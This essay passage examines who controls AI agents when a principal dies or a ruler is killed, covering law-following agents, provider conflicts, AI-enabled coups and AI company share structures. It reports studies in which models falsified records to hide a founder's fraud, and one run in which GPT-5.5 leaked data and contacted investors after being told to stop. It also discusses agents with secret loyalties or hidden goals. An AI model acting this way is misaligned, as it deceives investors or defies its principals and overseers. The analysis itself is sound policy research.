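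Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend short-lived, revocable credentials, which would make this practical and also show a bank or shop which company controls the agent. The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would have the US standards agency develop a standard for such credentials and the Federal Trade Commission keep a register of providers. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft would not require registered providers to use the standard.

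An act can be traced to a person who is not to blame for it. A daughter who has directed the agent for two days could hardly have found a false supplier that the agent added six months earlier. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. This test is also sensible for a new successor.

### Loyalty within the law

If punishment comes too late or does not work, developers can try to build agents that will not take part in the crime. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents in high-stakes work should be loyal to their principals only within the law. It calls an agent that would break the law for its principal an "AI henchman". Current models can already read laws and reason about them, so the proposal does not require programmers to translate statutes into code. The paper presents the proposal as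 an addition to human liability, mainly where liability is a weak safeguard.

Suppose the importer's daughter asks her own agent to find a poison whose effects a doctor would mistake for heart failure, or to write a false medical report about her mother. A law-following agent would refuse, even though the daughter is its principal and the victim is not, whereas a henchman would comply. If the daughter asked the importer's agent instead, it should also refuse, and it should warn the importer, who is its principal.

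Current models do not reliably meet this standard. In another simulation, Lynch and colleagues had an agent work for the founder of a failing company, who had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 13. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The researchers had again looked for scenarios that would produce failures, but the models differed enough to matter to anyone choosing an agent.

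Some runs went wrong in the opposite direction. In one, GPT-5.5 sent the founder's private information to a lawyer and later warned investors from his laptop, after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues consider refusal safer, because the agent might be mistaken about its user's guilt. If agents reported their principals, a relative could also get the importer removed by planting evidence of fraud in her files. An agent that suspects a crime should therefore be allowed to refuse an order, but never to suspend its principal or choose another one.

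An agent could also obey the law and still fail to protect its principal. A person can legally tell a doctor, truthfully, that their mother seems confused, and can legally persuade her to change her successor, short of undue influence. American law also generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so an agent that did only what the law required might say nothing while its own principal, or another agent's, collapsed. It needs a separate instruction to pass on any credible sign that a life is in danger, even when doing so is against its own interests, and no matter who its principal is.

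### When the provider has something to sell

The companies that build and train agents also have their own interests. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which in April 2025 introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon combined it with an assistant that uses the customer's shopping history, preferences and voice recordings. The service offers shoppers more choice, but Amazon has reasons to keep them in its app, collect data about their purchases from competitors, and favour its advertisers. Shoppers do not learn how the agent weighs these interests against their own. The brief describes these incentives but presents no evidence that Amazon has cheated anyone.

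Genasci Smith and colleagues propose four obligations for developers and the companies that offer agents:

- to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- to avoid steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
- to use data from the agent's work only to carry out instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
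- to obtain consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

They think disclosure is not enough on its own, because a user cannot see the options that the agent rejected. After a death, there may be no user to read it. If the importer's agent started to order packaging from one of the provider's partners at 5 per cent above the old price, the caretaker might mistake the increase for an ordinary price rise. So while nobody has full authority, the agent should use only existing suppliers, and the provider should not be able to add its partners to the list.

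The provider can also profit from delay. As an invented example, suppose it has a million customers who each pay $200 a month, and 1 per cent of them die each year. If it takes one month longer than necessary to act on each death, it collects an extra $2 million a year. Managers could cause this delay by understaffing the department that handles deaths, without wishing any customer dead. Fees charged after the date of death should go into a separate account, and the provider should keep only the part that covers work the caretaker approved.

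A third conflict arises when relatives disagree. If the daughter plans to renew the subscription and her uncle plans to cancel it, the provider has a reason to accept her documents and question his. An agent whose training favours its own survival, or whose provider trained it to keep customers, would also side with the daughter. The provider should carry out the decision of an independent fiduciary or a court, and neither it nor its agent should choose between the claimants.

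The Stanford proposal's duty of loyalty would apply only while an agent acts with delegated authority on a user's behalf, and death ordinarily ends that authority. A provider could therefore argue that its duty ended the night the importer died, when nobody was watching the agent. To cover a transfer, a statute or contract should state that the provider owes the same duty to her estate until a successor takes over, and to an incapacitated principal for as long as she lives.

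Families would still find it hard to enforce. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that few people would sue, because a breach is usually invisible to the user and does each person little harm. They want companies to report unauthorised actions and financial losses to the Federal Trade Commission. Those reports should include what agents did between a principal's death and the successor's first order, because a regulator comparing thousands of cases could notice a pattern that no single family would see.

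## When one person's AI agents run a company or a state

If the daughter murdered the furniture importer, a court could take the agent away and send the daughter to prison, but a general who murders a president may soon be choosing the judges. In 1762 Catherine II took the Russian throne from her husband, Peter III, who died about a week later in the custody of her supporters. Her government said he died of colic. Historians disagree about how much she knew, but no Russian court could investigate her, and she reigned for 34 years.

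Public power changes almost every quantity in the earlier formula for when harm pays. The prize may outweigh any punishment, and a winner who controls the police and the courts will probably never face one. Suppose that ruling a country is worth 1,000 on the scale that put the importer's agent at 10, and that a plotter has only a 5 per cent chance of success. The plot is then worth 50 to him. An ordinary murder had an assumed cost of 4, so even a punishment ten times as heavy would not deter him. (These figures are also invented.)

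Slayer rules therefore fail when a killer has the most to gain, because they need a court that he does not control. Any protection has to work before he takes power, while other people, or machines he does not control, can still refuse to recognise him.

### An army that obeys one person

A plotter who kills a ruler has always needed soldiers to follow his orders and officials to carry out his decrees, and he fails if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing those people with systems loyal to one leader. The report covers systems that outperform top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy, which were well beyond what existed when it was published.

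In the report's scenarios, a coup can happen even if nobody intends one at the start. In one, a country under threat hurries to buy robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Some of the robots then follow his illegal orders, including orders that help him seize power.

A chief executive who has replaced his staff with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until the army was using some of them. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it, though only as demonstrations.

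Forethought also warns that coup leaders could use AI to pursue their goals "far into the future". But when a leader died, the AI's behavior would show what it had been loyal to.

| Whom the agents obey | What they do when he dies | Who gains from killing him |
|---|---|---|
| The leader himself | Follow his last orders, or stop | Whoever those orders favour, or an enemy who wants them stopped |
| Whoever has his codes | Obey the next person to enter them | A bodyguard or aide who can steal the codes |
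| The heir he named | Obey the heir | The heir |
| The holder of his office | Obey whoever they recognise as the next holder | The next in line, or whoever controls that recognition |

Codes are an especially bad basis for loyalty. In an ordinary dictatorship, a bodyguard who shoots the ruler probably dies a few minutes later, because the generals have no reason to follow him. If the army consists of machines that obey whoever has a code, the bodyguard needs only the code to take command. A ruler who replaces his soldiers with such machines removes people who might overthrow him, but he also removes people whose consent an assassin would have needed.

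If agents obey only the leader, nobody can gain command of them by killing him. But after his death, the country would have an army that nobody could lawfully direct, still patrolling the streets under his orders.

If the AI systems were secretly loyal to her predecessor, the new president might not know that anything was wrong. They would obey her first orders while still serving his aims or waiting for instructions from his son. Forethought recommends that independent groups examine models, their training data and their training code for secret loyalties. A change of leader is a good time to repeat that examination, because a loyalty that looked like ordinary obedience under the old leader may be easier to detect once it conflicts with the new leader's orders.

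### The crown prince problem

Rulers faced a version of this problem long before AI. The political scientist John Herz described it in a 1952 article on succession in dictatorships, and it became known as the crown prince problem. A dictator who names a successor creates a rival, because the successor has a reason to want the dictator gone and gains a following as ambitious officials seek the successor's favor.

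The economist Gordon Tullock argued in his 1987 book *Autocracy* that an official successor has an unusually safe opportunity to murder the dictator, because the successor will be in charge of the investigation. A dictator who understands this will avoid naming a successor or will keep changing his choice.

Naming no successor is also dangerous, because the dictator's supporters cannot expect a reward from him after he dies and do not know whom to please instead. As he ages, each of them has to consider seizing power before someone else does. When he dies, the struggle to replace him favors the most ruthless candidate.

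AI agents worsen both sides of the dilemma. A named heir who takes command of an automated army does not need to win over officers, so the heir gains more power and gains it sooner. Without a named heir, the first faction to get control of the machines may win before the others have had time to meet.

### What kings and dictators show

In 2014 Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell tested one solution to the dilemma, using data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some of these states followed primogeniture, in which the crown passed to the king's eldest son. In others it went to an older relative such as a brother, or the nobles elected the next king. Rebels and rivals deposed fewer monarchs under primogeniture.

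Kokkonen and Sundell's explanation is that a son has time to wait for the throne. Suppose a king of 45 expects to live another 20 years. His 20-year-old son will inherit at 40, with much of his life ahead. The king's 43-year-old brother would be 63, if he lived that long, so he has far more to gain from removing the king early. The nobles also know whom to stay on good terms with, and can expect the son to reward them for loyalty to his father.

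A later study by the same researchers covered civil wars in 28 European states over eight centuries. It focused on monarchs' natural deaths, because civil war cannot have caused them. The risk of war rose substantially after a succession, but less where the crown passed by primogeniture.

Modern dictatorships show a similar pattern. Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein reported in 2017 that dictators faced fewer coup attempts when their regimes had established rules for succession. Stable regimes may be more likely to adopt such rules, so Frantz and Stein also used instrumental variables, a statistical method meant to separate the effect of the rules from that of stability, and the results supported the same conclusion. They argue that officials in line for power have a reason to wait, which makes it harder for a plotter to recruit them.

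These results seem to contradict Herz and Tullock, who expected a known successor to be dangerous. Part of the difference comes from how the successor gets the position. A ruler can replace a favourite he picked, just as Elmer Palmer's grandfather could have changed his will and cut Palmer out. An eldest son, or an official whose post comes next under a written rule, is more secure and has less reason to try to take power early.

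Another part may reflect murders the studies could not count. Depositions and coups are public, but if a crown prince secretly poisoned his father, the records would show a natural death and an orderly succession, making the rule look safer than it was.

The findings weaken the case for secretly naming a successor to control agents with public power. In a family company, such secrecy usually leads to a lawsuit at worst, but uncertainty about who will command an army may itself start a war.

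Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected data on 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. They compared the killings with serious attempts that failed, because luck often determines whether an attempt succeeds. In 1939, for instance, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions.

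Zaryab Iqbal and Christopher Zorn studied every assassination of a head of state between 1952 and 1997 and found, less encouragingly, that the killings led to more political turmoil, especially in countries where succession was informal and unregulated. Many of the autocracies that Jones and Olken found moving towards democracy presumably had no firm succession rule either.

Both findings can be true, because a country can go through riots on the way to an election and the two studies made different comparisons. Even with the 13-point effect that Jones and Olken found, most autocracies stay as they were. But their result is awkward for anyone designing a transfer rule, because an assassin who wants democracy and does not care about his own survival may sometimes get what he wants. A rule can stop a death from making anyone rich or powerful more easily than it can stop the death from having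 political effects.

None of this evidence comes from a state run by AI agents. Kings needed nobles and dictators needed officers, and the explanations for why succession rules work depend on what those people expect from the next ruler. Those explanations would not apply to agents that simply obey the rightful holder of an office. If such agents replaced most of the officers, a clear succession rule might work better than it ever has, because there would be fewer people to recruit into a plot. But the rule might also matter less than who controls the list of rightful holders. The historical studies cannot show which of these is more likely.

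### When a killing changes the party in power

A democracy has fewer reasons to fear a designated successor, but killing its leader can still move power from one party to another. Under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, the Speaker of the House of Representatives comes next after the US Vice President, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet. Either congressional leader may belong to the party that lost the presidential election.

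Vice President Spiro Agnew resigned in October 1973. For about eight weeks, until Congress confirmed Gerald Ford as his replacement, the Democratic Speaker of the House, Carl Albert, was next in line to succeed Richard Nixon, a Republican. Killing Nixon during those weeks could have given the presidency to the party that lost the 1972 election.

Critics of the law argue that this rewards an assassin who wants the other party in power. It also gives Congress a reason to remove a president, or to delay confirming a new vice president. The legal scholars Akhil Amar and Vikram Amar argued in 1995 for putting cabinet members next in line instead, partly because that would preserve the policies and party voters had chosen. An opponent who killed the president would then get another president with similar views.

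The argument for putting the Speaker of the House next in line after the vice president is democratic legitimacy. When Harry Truman became president in 1945, the vice presidency was vacant and the Secretary of State was next in line. Truman objected that he could in effect appoint his own successor, a power he thought no president should have in a democracy. Voters had at least elected the Speaker to the House, and its members had chosen him to lead them. By the time Truman signed the law that moved the Speaker up in 1947, Republicans had won the House, so the law put a political opponent next in line for his office.

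Keeping the same party in power does not remove every motive for killing a leader. Charles Guiteau shot President James Garfield in 1881. Both men were Republicans, but Guiteau wanted the party's Stalwart faction in charge and expected Vice President Chester Arthur, a Stalwart, to give it government jobs. Guiteau was hanged, and Arthur, as president, later signed a law that reduced the use of such jobs as political rewards.

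Cabinet succession creates better incentives, but Truman was right that an appointed successor has a weak claim to govern for years. To address both concerns, a cabinet member from the president's party could hold the presidency only until a special election a few months later. The assassin's party would gain a chance to win that election, but not the office itself. The drawback is that the country would have to hold an election campaign just after losing its president and perhaps its vice president.

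If AI agents carried out much of a president's work, a change of party would take effect faster. A new president now has to replace thousands of officials, and the old ones can resign, object or delay. Agents could switch to the opposite policy the same day. Limiting an acting president to urgent matters until the election would therefore reduce an assassin's gain by more than it would today.

### Who would inherit an AI company

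Private companies build the most capable AI systems, and at some of these companies one person has enough votes to choose the board. That person's death could change who sets the rules for models that millions of people use.

At Meta, that person is Mark Zuckerberg. According to the company's risk factors, as reproduced by TipRanks, his shares will go to "the persons or entities that he has designated" if he dies. The sentence names no one and covers only death. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 342 million Class B shares and 2,196 million Class A shares in April. Class B shares make up about 13 per cent of the stock but, at ten votes each, carry about 61 per cent of the votes. An heir would take over most of Zuckerberg's power if the conversion terms in Meta's charter let the inherited shares keep all ten votes.

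Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX has owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, since a merger on 2 February 2026. Musk had about 85 per cent of its votes before it sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation*, the charter it filed that month, gives ten votes to each Class B share. A Class B share normally becomes an ordinary one-vote share when it changes hands, even if that happens by operation of law, as it does at a death. But it keeps its ten votes if it goes to:

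- a spouse, former spouse, domestic partner, parent or grandparent;
- a descendant, a sibling or a sibling's descendant;
- a trust whose trustees are such relatives, professional trustees or people they appoint, and which meets the charter's other conditions.

Whoever receives the shares this way can pass them to their own relatives on the same terms. No clause ends the extra votes when Musk dies, when he becomes incapacitated or on a fixed date, so the family could keep control for generations.

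Some other companies instead convert super-voting shares into ordinary ones when their holder dies, as in a filing hosted by CapEdge. An heir then inherits the shares' value but not the control that came with them, much like the family of an importer whose trustee directs the agent.

At SpaceX, one Class B share could be enough for control. CII (2026), an American council of institutional investors, objected in a letter to the company that Class B holders would elect 51 per cent of the directors as long as a single such share existed. If Musk left one Class B share to a nephew and the rest to friends, and nobody else held any, the friends' shares would become ordinary shares and the nephew would choose a majority of the board.

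Some of Musk's votes might disappear if he dies. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two awards totalling about 1.3 billion Class B shares, which he can vote now but will own only if the company meets targets such as a Martian colony of a million people. Both awards require him to keep working at SpaceX, so his heirs would presumably not inherit those shares unless the award agreements make an exception for death.

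Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) point out in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* that control "would presumably pass" to Musk's heirs or to whoever manages his trusts, and that the prospectus does not identify them. They object on behalf of investors, who cannot judge the risk. The secrecy probably does little to protect Musk, because his relatives are likely to know more than the shareholders, and the people kept uninformed are mainly those who have no opportunity to harm him.

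Incapacity could be harder to resolve than death. The charter makes Musk chairman and chief executive "if willing", and removing him from either post requires a majority of the Class B votes. If he had a stroke, whoever could vote his shares would decide whether to remove him. Giving someone else voting control generally counts as a transfer, so giving an independent lawyer long-term power to vote the shares might turn them into ordinary shares. Giving his brother the same power would not. The charter allows a safer choice, a trust run by a professional trustee, but does not require it.

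Anthropic's arrangement is less personal, though its founders also keep a great deal of power. It filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, with five classes of common stock and only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Seven people, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, belong to a company called Founder LLC (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), which owns one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes.

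Founder LLC owns the share, so one founder's death would not pass it to an heir. Any other effects would depend on the members' agreement. If the surviving members decide by majority and the dead founder's family gets no vote, killing one of the seven changes the result only when the group is closely divided. For example, killing someone in a four-to-three majority would leave a tie.

Under Anthropic's new structure, a separate trust elects most directors, while the founders' 50.1 per cent applies to general shareholder matters, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and rules meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a class of stock that elects directors. The plan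 was for them to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

A trustee cannot leave the post to a child, and has no shares that rise in value if a founder dies. This is a clear advantage over Meta and SpaceX if the trust can resist the shareholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from before the share sale, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. If they still can, whoever controls enough votes to do so has the final say.

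In all three companies, votes give only indirect command of the models. A new controlling shareholder has to choose directors, who choose a chief executive, who gives orders to engineers. This requires the cooperation of many people and leaves time for a court to act against an heir who killed for the shares. This protection would weaken if AI agents replaced the engineers and took orders from the chief executive alone. Forethought therefore recommends security measures that work even against a company's own senior executives.

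### A person, an office or the law

When an agent serves one named person, it is clear whom the agent should obey until that person dies. An agent that serves an office can serve the next holder, as a country's tax officials do when a president dies. The office also limits what the successor gets, since a new president receives the powers of the presidency but not her predecessor's private savings or letters.

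Attaching authority to an office does not by itself make the office-holder safer. The next in line still gains from the office-holder's death, and whoever can get the agents to recognise him as the successor gains the most. Suppose a bomb kills a president. The vice president claims the office, but the defence minister accuses him of planting the bomb and claims it too. Agents instructed to obey "the president" cannot follow that instruction until somebody tells them who the president is. If one official keeps the record of who holds each office, plotters only have to capture or bribe that official.

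Recognition of a successor should therefore use threshold control, with several independent bodies having to confirm the successor. For example, confirmation could require any two of the highest court, the legislature and the electoral authority. Until then, the agents could keep running air defence, hospitals and pensions, but refuse to arrest politicians, send forces into the streets or change their own rules. Freezing everything would be a mistake, because a foreign enemy would then gain from the killing, just as the importer's business rival gained when her agent stopped.

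The delay would be dangerous if human soldiers were attacking parliament, because the lawful successor would want every available force at once. The rule could let the agents defend the three confirming bodies against an armed attack without waiting for a president's order, though plotters might then try to fake an attack.

If developers train the agents to be loyal only within the law, the law can also limit what they will do for a president whose title nobody disputes. The robots in Forethought's scenario would then not follow illegal orders. This would help less in a country where the ruler writes the laws. A dictator's parliament could quickly legalise his coup, and his judges could confirm it. Agents that accepted every new law would accept that one too, but agents that chose which laws to respect would be making political decisions that nobody had authorised them to make.

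For this reason, the number of people who can direct the machines matters, as well as the instructions the machines are given. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. If one general commanded a tenth of the forces and the rest had separate chains of command, killing the head of state would not give that general the other nine-tenths. Dividing command slows a joint response, so governments under threat will be tempted to centralize it again.

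### Would one secure ruler be safer?

Some people who worry about AI risk think dividing power is more dangerous than concentrating it. In the 2026 version of this argument, powerful AI differs from earlier weapons because it can invent new weapons and build stronger AI. If many people control such systems, the most vicious may strike first, and nobody can prepare a defence against every weapon an AI might invent. One person or a small group with a decisive lead could prevent such attacks.

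Supporters of the argument also dispute that power corrupts. Past rulers did much of their harm because they feared rivals, needed other people's labour or land, or believed advisers who were afraid to tell them the truth. A ruler with a loyal and honest superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Most people have some goodwill towards others, so supporters expect that most rulers would become better over decades or centuries of safety and honest advice. They admit a risk, which they guess at 1 to 10 per cent, that the person in charge would be truly horrible and stay that way. They would also prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better.

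No historical evidence can test this directly, because no ruler has ever been so secure. The claim about fear is plausible, but the ruler in the argument has a very long time to improve, while a human ruler might have thirty years. Then someone else takes over, who may lack the first ruler's good intentions or even be horrible. If each of ten successive rulers has an independent 1 per cent chance of being horrible, the chance that at least one is horrible is about 10 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 65 per cent. A contest for the position could make the odds worse, because one of the argument's own premises is that competition for power favours bad people.

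A mortal ruler is also not fully secure. As he ages, his family and officials begin to plan for his death, and an heir who will receive absolute power has a very strong motive to hasten it. The ruler's AI might protect him from poison and bullets, but he would still have to wonder whom it would obey after his death. The fear that was supposed to disappear would return late in his life, when his judgement might also be failing.

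A superintelligence might keep a ruler alive indefinitely. That would put off the succession, but death has been the one reliable limit on bad rulers. Jones and Olken found that countries sometimes become more democratic after an autocrat is assassinated, which could not happen under a ruler who never died. If he died in an accident after three centuries in which nobody else had governed, his successor would have no experience and no rivals.

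The argument about fear does support one kind of transfer rule. If rulers behave worse when someone gains by killing them, a rule under which nobody gains should make them behave better as well as live longer. After the ruler's death, absolute command could end and authority could pass to several institutions with limited powers. No single heir would then gain absolute power by hastening the ruler's death. The ruler would have to set this up while he was still able to reverse it, and his AI would have to carry it out after his death, when he could no longer enforce it.
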